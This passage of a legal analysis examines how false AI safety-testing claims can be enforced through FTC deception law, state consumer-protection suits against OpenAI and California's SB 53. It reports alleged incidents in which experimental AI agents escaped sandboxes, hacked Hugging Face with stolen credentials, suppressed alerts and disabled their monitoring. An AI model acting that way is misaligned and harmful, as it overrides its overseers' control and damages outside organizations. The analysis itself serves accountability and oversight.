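A developer that breaks a pledge may face little risk from private lawsuits but still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The FTC can act without a contract, a federal payment or proof that anyone lied on purpose. However, its remedies are weaker, and for a first offense it can usually make the developer stop but cannot fine it.

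### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in some other practice.
- That was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
- It was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

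The FTC does not have to find a customer the claim fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledges in comments to the agency. The company's motive does not matter either, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. If the hypothetical developer's executives sincerely believed that all eight biology tests had taken place, that belief would be a good defense under the False Claims Act but not under Section 5.

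Fine print also protects the developer less here. A disclaimer in the terms of service may limit what a business customer can recover, but Sayyed notes that it does not cure a misleading impression the company created more prominently elsewhere. However, customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so Section 5 helps them only if the FTC decides to act.

### Evidence before the claim

A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. The amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, and what experts in the field would expect. If a company says it has a particular kind of proof, it must have at least that proof. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court largely upheld the agency's findings against a pomegranate juice company that had advertised clinical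 evidence of health benefits. The court agreed that the company's studies were not good enough to support its claims.

This rule helps with the half of the invented sentence that is harder to challenge, the claim that the model "stayed below our threshold". That claim may be true, and under most other laws a plaintiff would have to show that it was false or misleading. The FTC could instead argue that the developer had no reasonable basis for the claim because it had run only four of its eight tests. Running the other four after release would not help the developer, even if the model passed them all.

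A developer that ran all eight tests would have a better defense, though perhaps not a complete one. Experts might think the tests too weak to support any conclusion about biological misuse. The FTC would then have to persuade a court that experts in the field expect more, which is difficult while they have no agreed standard.

### The argument that public commitments are enforceable

Soon after seven companies made their safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could already enforce them. The firm reasoned that the agency can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, wherever the promise appears. Senior executives had affirmed the commitments in public, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. The firm conceded that many of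 the commitments were vague or concerned the future, but thought the promise to test models internally and externally was "actionable now".

The precedents come mainly from privacy law. American companies could once voluntarily join a program called Safe Harbor, later replaced by Privacy Shield, by certifying that they handled Europeans' personal data according to set principles. In January 2014, twelve companies settled FTC charges that they had claimed to hold current Safe Harbor certifications after letting them lapse. The FTC did not allege that they had mishandled anyone's data.

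The FTC has also pursued a certifier, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each company every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. An outside evaluator that claimed to have run AI safety tests it never ran would face a similar complaint.

These precedents support holding companies to voluntary statements, but the support is stronger when it is clear what would make a statement false. A Safe Harbor certification was either current or not, whereas the White House red-teaming pledge set no minimum. Kelley Drye replies that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". That helps the FTC if the developer's wording suggests thorough testing, but the agency would still have to show what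 consumers took the words to mean. Most of the privacy cases also ended in settlements, as the firm admits, so courts have rarely tested the theory.

### Would a consumer care about catastrophic risk?

Materiality is the weakest point in the argument. In a privacy case, the customer's own data are at stake. But someone who pays $20 a month for help with emails may never think about whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Even if it could, cancelling the subscription would do little to make the customer safer.

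The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so it would start with an advantage. According to Sayyed, claims about central characteristics such as performance, health or safety also properly carry this presumption. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with a survey showing that customers choose models based on price and speed.

Two FTC cases are also good precedents for products whose hidden defect mainly harms people other than the buyer. ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it claimed would make plastic biodegrade within a few years. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's deception order against the company in 2017, even though a plastic bag carries groceries equally well whether or not it later biodegrades. In 2016 the FTC sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean" diesel cars that contained software to cheat emissions tests. The cars drove well, and the extra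 pollution mostly harmed people who did not own one.

The FTC would want evidence that people would have paid less for a chatbot, or gone elsewhere, if they had known about the missing tests. Consumers seem worried about AI in general, but that doesn't show how they choose between chatbots. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep it under human control.

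Where the developer made the claim would probably matter too. A sentence on the page where people subscribe is very likely material. It is harder to show that the same sentence is material on page 150 of a system card, unless salespeople or news reports repeated it to customers. The FTC has an easier case when the customers are businesses, because a laboratory or hospital has obvious reasons to ask about misuse testing and the agency can protect organizations as well as individuals.

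### Cases about what AI products could do

The FTC has not brought a public case over a frontier developer's catastrophic-risk tests. Its closest cases concern companies that overstated how well an AI product worked.

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text in independent testing |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition software | Trained on millions of faces, with no racial or gender bias | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, with no adequate evidence on bias |
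| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detected weapons while ignoring harmless items | Missed a seven-inch knife at a school; false alarms reached 50% after the school raised the sensitivity |

The most useful comparison is Workado, whose detector was little better than a coin toss on ordinary writing. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model to work on academic text. A company can therefore mislead people by presenting a score from one kind of test as a general result. A developer could make the same mistake by testing its model only in English and then reporting that it "refuses biological-misuse requests".

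IntelliVision is closer to the invented developer, since some of its false claims were about the work behind the product. According to the FTC, it reached the larger number it claimed by using variants of images of the same roughly 100,000 people. The Evolv complaint describes how a student was stabbed with the knife in October 2022 and how raising the scanner's sensitivity afterwards caused the false alarms, but it doesn't offer a simple comparison of claimed and actual figures.

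In a fourth case, DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC treated the lack of testing as part of the violation even though DoNotPay had not claimed to have run such tests.

All four companies settled. According to Sayyed's comment, the orders against IntelliVision and DoNotPay became final in January 2025, and the one against Workado became final on 21 August 2025. The FTC filed the Evolv order in a federal court in Massachusetts in November 2024. None of the four orders appears to have been withdrawn by late November 2026, although the current administration has told the FTC to look for orders it should withdraw.

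### An order first, penalties later

The FTC's basic remedy for a false testing claim is an order. The Workado order bars the company from making claims about its detector's accuracy without reliable evidence, and requires it to notify customers and report on its compliance. IntelliVision must have competent and reliable testing behind its claims and keep records of how it tested. Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which may have cost it more than a small fine. None of these three companies paid a fine or refunds under its order, but DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

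Until 2021, the FTC could often get large refunds by going straight to court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The section lets the agency ask for an injunction, and courts had long read it as also allowing them to order repayment. Volkswagen's customers received more than $9.5 billion through settlements that included the FTC's case under this section. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a challenge to a $1.27 billion order against Scott Tucker and his companies over a payday-loan business that misled borrowers. The Court held that the power to grant an "injunction" under Section 13(b) does not include the power to award money.

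The FTC can still seek refunds under another section, but in an ordinary deception case it must first win an administrative order and then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that claimed to have run four tests, knowing it had not, would probably meet that standard. The agency would still need to work out what subscribers lost, and by then the model might be several versions out of date.

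The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties mainly when a company violates an existing order. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to comply can count as a separate violation. If a developer violated an order by leaving a false testing claim online for 100 days, the maximum would be about $5.3 million, counting each day as a violation. A court could also count violations differently, such as by the number of separate misleading statements.

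In 2011, for example, Google accepted an FTC order after allegedly breaking privacy promises when it launched a social network. The next year, the FTC alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking and had falsely said that it followed a voluntary advertising industry code. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. The voluntary code carried no fine, but the FTC could seek one for an alleged violation of the 2011 order.

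The same could happen with safety testing. A developer's first false claim might lead only to legal fees and embarrassment, but an FTC order would then expose it to penalties for similar claims, commonly for 20 years. No frontier developer appears to be under an FTC order about its safety tests. Google and Meta are under privacy orders, which would not cover a claim about biology tests.

The FTC can also impose penalties for a first offense if a company breaks certain formal rules, or knowingly does something the agency has already held unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. No such rule specifically covers AI safety testing. A developer could argue that older cases about juice or supplements did not tell it which AI tests it needed.

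### The proposed statement on accuracy

The Commission's most prominent recent move on AI deception concerns politics more than safety testing. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on 1 July 2026, would treat some undisclosed design choices as deceptive. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC's premise is that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems give the best output reasonably achievable. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal, such as correcting "historical injustices", would probably be deceiving its customers.

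A model's ordinary errors would not count as deception. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that a company could still break the law by misstating how often its model makes things up. The same reasoning applies easily to safety reports. A developer would not deceive anyone merely by releasing a model that escaped its sandbox in 3% of tests, but it would if it told customers that the rate was 0.3%.

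The proposal is less clear about safety features that frustrate the user. Sayyed reports that a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content the Constitution does not protect. He thinks those exemptions may be sensible but finds no basis for them in the deception test, since an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a customer away from what she wanted. If a later Commission dropped the footnote, a developer might have to describe its refusals more fully to avoid a complaint.

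Civil-liberties groups oppose the whole statement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that it would violate the First Amendment by letting a federal agency decide which AI answers are accurate. The groups compare it to a rule that newspapers must either convince the government that they put accuracy first or print a prominent warning. They also argue that the FTC cannot use a policy statement to override state AI laws, and that this Commission would enforce it unequally, treating xAI leniently and Anthropic harshly. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organizations joined, also urges the FTC to withdraw the statement.

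The critics' objections do little to weaken the case against false testing claims. Public Knowledge and its partners accept that Section 5 covers companies' marketing and security claims, and they cite the Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv cases as correct uses of it. They also suggest that test results could substantiate claims developers already make voluntarily. A company's statement about which tests it ran describes its own conduct, so the FTC can judge it without deciding what a model ought to say about history.

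PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had given no date for a decision on the proposal, and no final version appears to have become public by late November. The FTC can already sue over a false testing claim, and adopting the proposal would not create new legal duties, because a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets existing law.

### The investigation of AI laboratories

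On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the AI industry. The inquiry covers unfair and deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which carries a New York Times report, cites a person who said the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency requested documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. Investigators can then compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff were writing at the time.

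On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also includes METR, the outside group that both companies had used to analyze incidents, so the FTC may be able to check a developer's account against an evaluator's. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

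The FTC may end up basing its case on unfairness, which would have little to do with what the companies said. The agency can ban a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits do not outweigh the harm. An agent that breaks into a website might meet that test even if its developer had never published a safety claim. The documents about testing would then be evidence of carelessness. A deception case would set a more useful precedent for testing claims, and the agency's request for marketing materials suggests it is at least considering one.

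### How much depends on the Commission

The FTC chooses which cases to bring, and its choices can change quickly. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He later became chairman, and the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* treats the reversal as a key example of the agency's move away from theories that might burden AI innovation.

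That move followed the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review past investigations and orders and to seek changes to any order that unduly burdened innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The agency has since become less willing to pursue companies over what their AI can do, but it still pursues false statements about it. It finalized the Workado order a month after the plan appeared. A case over a false testing claim would fit this approach, because the FTC would be objecting to the claim and not to the model's abilities.

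Political control still affects which false claims the agency notices. President Trump ordered the FTC to write its accuracy statement, and the Commission, which has five seats, approved the proposal by two votes to none (FTC, 2026). Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with the same companies. If the FTC sued a developer the White House dislikes and ignored a similar false claim by one it favors, the first developer could argue that the case was retaliation. Courts rarely accept that defense, but it would be more plausible if the FTC's case relied on vague marketing language than on a log showing four missing tests.

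## What are the states testing in their suits over safety statements?

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim, but state attorneys general often can, because every state has a law against deceptive business practices and many of these laws allow a penalty for a first offense. By the end of November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, partly over what it told people about safety. No court has decided whether any of those statements was false, so the states' allegations remain unproven. The closest completed case is a much smaller one from Texas.

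### A hallucination rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used AI to summarize patients' conditions for medical staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. Such software sometimes "hallucinates", or presents something false as fact. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

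A company needs to check many summaries to support such a low rate. If it checked 300,000 and found no severe errors, it could claim a rate below 1 per 100,000 with about 95% confidence. Finding none in 10,000 would support only a rate below about 1 per 3,300. The company could also lower the rate without improving the software by counting fewer errors as "severe".

Pieces settled in September 2024. It paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. For five years, whenever it advertises a figure like this one, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and harmful uses.

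Under the same terms, the hypothetical developer could not say only that its model "stayed below our threshold". It would also have to explain how it measured the result, which would force it either to admit that it ran only four of its eight biology tests or to tell a second, more specific lie. But Pieces was selling to hospitals, which had an obvious reason to care about errors in patient summaries, and the settlement left open whether a judge would have agreed with Texas.

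### The assurances California calls misleading

California's suit, *People v. OpenAI*, concerns what the company said about its research. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

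Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice says in its complaint that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that its testing was safe. The table compares those assurances with the state's allegations, including one, reported by the Associated Press, about disabled monitoring.

| What OpenAI allegedly told people | What California alleges |
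|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. |
| Its sandboxes were secure enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage. | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. |
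| It monitored its models robustly. | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It removed or left out safeguards during training and experiments, and failed to follow its own internal policies. |

The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, and OpenAI's exact words will matter a great deal. A single escape would disprove a promise that no agent could escape, but a statement that the company uses secure sandboxes is harder to disprove, because a well-built sandbox can still fail once.

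The 80 losses of control may be better evidence than the attack itself, depending on when they happened. OpenAI's praise of its sandboxes looks misleading if dozens of escapes had already occurred. If most of the escapes came later, they show only that the sandboxes turned out to be worse than OpenAI had said.

"Constant oversight" is also ambiguous. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. OpenAI might say that an automated monitor running day and night is constant oversight. The state could answer that readers would expect the monitor to keep working when an agent tried to switch it off.

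The allegation about missing safeguards is weaker on its own. Developers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's biology tests. Removing them would make the assurance misleading only if people reasonably understood it to cover research models as well as the products they could buy. But the claims about isolation matter more when safeguards are removed, because the sandbox may be the main protection left.

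OpenAI's later statement that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools is more exact. The company published it two days after California sued, so the state could not have included it in the original complaint. The state could ask to add it if the company's logs show that some of these deployments were not monitored.

### Does breaking an internal policy break the law?

California's claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a fraudulent, unfair or unlawful practice, and the state has to prove something different for each. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove intent. This test is close to the federal test for deception, and it fits the alleged assurances about testing. A harmful practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing misleading, though California courts have never settled on a single test for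 unfairness in consumer cases.

An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. A company's internal policy isn't a law, so breaking it isn't automatically an unlawful practice. The complaint's introduction uses OpenAI's alleged breach of its own policies mainly to explain why the company's public assurances were misleading. If a company tells customers it follows a policy, evidence that it ignored the policy can support a deception claim.

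A breach can be unlawful by itself if a statute makes the policy binding. Under a California privacy law, for example, a website operator can break the law by failing to follow its own posted privacy policy. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, could similarly make safety frameworks binding. But the caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and neither the introduction nor the news reports of the suit mention SB 53. That evidence doesn't support calling this an SB 53 case, although the detailed allegations could still rely on SB 53 for a claim under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law.

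The best-known accusation that OpenAI broke SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a private watchdog, which said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its framework required against misbehavior (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

California also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK. To argue that this was an unlawful practice because hacking is a crime, the state would have to connect a person's decision to what the agents did. Computer-crime laws generally require someone to have gained access knowingly, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents' dangerous actions.

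### What Bonta does not have to prove

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Voters changed the law that year, and a private plaintiff must now show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. If the claim is about a misleading statement, they must also show that they relied on it. A ChatGPT subscriber would therefore have to show that they paid because they believed OpenAI's research sandboxes were secure, and few subscribers could truthfully claim that.

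Bonta only has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the statements were likely to deceive the public, so he doesn't have to find such a subscriber. He can also seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot. A judge would decide this part of the case, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties and an injunction under this law.

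Attorneys general can also demand documents before suing. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced such a demand to OpenAI at the end of September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. If this is true, California sued before seeing much of the best evidence, such as internal warnings about the sandbox. The state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

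### Statements to the public and free speech

OpenAI could argue that its comments about research were part of a public debate about AI rather than sales claims. The First Amendment gives political speech much stronger protection than advertising, and it doesn't protect misleading advertising at all. The outcome may therefore depend on where OpenAI made each statement and who it expected to read it.

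California's Supreme Court faced a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). After critics accused Nike of using factories that mistreated workers, the company defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university athletic directors. Marc Kasky, an activist who did not claim that the statements had harmed him, sued Nike under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law. Nike said it was taking part in a debate about globalization, but the court ruled 4–3 that its statements could count as commercial speech.

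The majority looked at who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike was a business describing its own operations to influence people who might buy its shoes. The intended audience could also include reporters and reviewers who were likely to repeat the message to customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the free-speech question. Nike settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

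The ruling helps California because a developer that describes its own sandboxes is also describing how it makes its product. The ruling could also apply to a system card written mainly for researchers, if the developer expected journalists to report the results to customers. Kasky could not bring the case today because he had lost no money, but an attorney general could.

The precedent has limits. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that AI companies should test their models in secure environments, that would be an opinion about policy. The statement "We test our models in secure environments" on a page for business customers is much closer to advertising. OpenAI can still argue that customers choose ChatGPT for what it can do and don't care how the company isolates its experiments. The state might have a stronger argument about businesses that give OpenAI's agents access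 to their computers, since they could worry about an agent that defeats its controls during testing.

California lets defendants file a special motion to end a lawsuit early if they say it targets their speech. OpenAI probably can't use that motion here, because it doesn't apply to enforcement actions that the attorney general brings in the people's name. OpenAI could still raise the First Amendment as an ordinary defense.

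### How many violations is one misleading statement?

The $2,500 maximum applies to each violation, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't define what counts as one violation. The earlier estimate of about $400,000 counted each incident as a violation. That method fits a claim that each loss of control was an unfair practice, but it fits a deception claim less well, because an agent's escape is not a statement to anyone.

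In deception cases, courts have often counted violations by the number of misleading materials or the number of people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, finding that the company had sold surgical mesh with instructions and marketing materials that left out serious risks. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, so the $302 million covered roughly 240,000 violations. The appeals court struck about $42 million more in penalties for conversations between salespeople and doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the salespeople had said.

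Suppose the invented developer puts its false sentence on its sign-up page, and 50,000 Californians read it before subscribing. The maximum penalty is $125 million if each reader counts as a separate violation, but $2,500 if publishing the page counts as one. Judges must consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much money the defendant has, so the penalty could fall anywhere between those figures.

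To get a large penalty, California would need similar evidence about OpenAI's audience. Records of which customers received a security document would help. Counting the people misled by a comment on a podcast would be much harder.

Before ordering OpenAI to surrender profits, a judge would have to work out which profits came from misleading people about sandboxes, and there may be no good way to separate those from the profits OpenAI earned because people liked its models. The injunction is easier to define. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that it would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

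### Public nuisance

California's second claim is public nuisance, an old legal remedy for harms like polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A private person could sue for public nuisance only after suffering an injury different from everyone else's. Hugging Face might qualify, but an ordinary internet user worried about the next attack probably wouldn't.

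California has used public nuisance successfully against companies before. Ten of its cities and counties sued three paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it poisoned children. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment against them in 2017, and the companies later agreed to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The court reasoned in part that a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it.

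OpenAI would find that argument harder to make, because its agents were running in its own tests. It could argue instead that breaking into one company's servers wrongs that company and its users, not the public. The other alleged incidents therefore matter to the state. IBTimes UK reports that they include access to non-public data from Australian government websites. An injury in Australia doesn't obviously interfere with the rights of Californians, but it may help show that the danger extends beyond Hugging Face.

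California could win stricter controls on testing through its nuisance claim alone, without a ruling on the company's safety statements. That might be good for public safety, but it would do little to help the next attorney general sue over a false system card.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem and points to its improved safeguards, an independent report it commissioned and published, and its notices to the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The company has called the attack a "warning shot".

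These replies mostly concern what OpenAI did after the attack. If its earlier assurances were misleading, later improvements would not make them true. The improvements could still persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary or that the penalty should be small. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unusually careless, but it doesn't show that the company described the testing accurately.

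No formal response from OpenAI appears to have become public by early December, which isn't surprising because a defendant in California usually has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, a Reuters report from the weekend after the filing, reports only that Bonta repeated his accusations.

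### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT users and to people those users hurt. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, including to parents, while the chatbot encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance.

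Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o, released in 2024, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint adds that OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the company had not cut corners on safety.

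A short test doesn't make a statement false unless the company suggested that it had done more. If OpenAI had told parents only that it tested GPT-4o before release, that could be true even if the testing lasted one week. If it had told them that its safety staff had all the time they needed, the alleged dispute with Altman would contradict that. The shortened testing may be more useful for Florida's negligence claim, which can succeed without any statement by the company.

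Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times California's. But the state can get it only if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The alleged warnings from safety staff would therefore matter for the penalty as well as for negligence. Florida has also sued Altman personally, and he could be liable if the state proves that he took part in the deception.

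On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All eight suits allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and that they also cite cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI says it has added age-specific protections and will keep improving them. These suits have a simpler connection to consumers than California's, because a parent who reads that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers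 may let a child use it.

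## What changes when a statute forbids false statements about a developer's own safety framework?

California sued OpenAI under laws that apply to every kind of business. The state also has a law specifically for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether it is doing so. The state can enforce these duties without finding a customer who relied on a false statement or an official who paid because of one.

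### Who has to publish what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text.

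SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't set any thresholds or specify any tests.

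The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report, so the law now requires part of a document that developers used to publish voluntarily. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

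A law that forces companies to publish their views on risk could face a First Amendment challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined terms like hate speech and extremism. A developer could argue that deciding which AI risks are catastrophic is also a matter of opinion. California could reply that states may generally require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, such as which tests they ran.

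The ban on false statements is easier to defend because it doesn't force anyone to speak. But it isn't limited to advertising, so the free-speech questions in California's suit could arise here too.

### What the ban adds to a pledge

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about whether it is following its framework.

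Suppose the hypothetical developer is large and its framework promises eight biology tests before every release. It has run four but claimed to have completed all eight. The claim is probably an unlawful statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Skipping the other four tests is a separate failure to comply with its own framework. If the claim appears in the transparency report, the report may also break the rule requiring a summary of the developer's actual assessments and results.

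If the developer had only pledged to run the tests, probably nobody could have sued over the four it skipped. Under SB 53 the attorney general can sue without showing a payment, a victim or a financial loss, and may also avoid arguing about whether chatbot subscribers care about pathogens. But SB 53 doesn't define "materially", so a judge would have to decide whose decisions the false statement could have affected.

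The ban exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who approved the sentence without asking anyone or checking the test records might sincerely have believed it, but that approval would be hard to call reasonable. Ordinary carelessness can therefore be enough for liability, unlike under the False Claims Act. The exception applies only to false statements, so a developer that missed one of the eight tests would still have broken its framework, even if it reasonably believed it had run them all.

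SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty applies only to large developers. SB 53 also forbids smaller frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty if they do. The attorney general might still sue a smaller developer under the Unfair Competition Law, since breaking SB 53 is an unlawful practice. That law would also let the attorney general ask a court to order the developer to stop, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention.

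The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and about 26 minutes for one with revenue of $20 billion a year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill. Neither a $1 million nor a $10 million penalty would deter a company that expects to lose hundreds of millions by delaying a release. A court's finding that the developer lied could cost it more than the penalty, because investors and customers could use the evidence in their own lawsuits.

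SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But unlike a relator, the employee receives no share of any penalty.

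### The incentive to promise less

The developer still writes the standard it has to meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in February that the law's minimum requirements were low.

Punishing broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises eight tests and runs seven has broken the law, while a rival that promises three and runs all three has complied. The first company could also cut its list to four. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change, but SB 53 gives the state no power to reject a weak justification.

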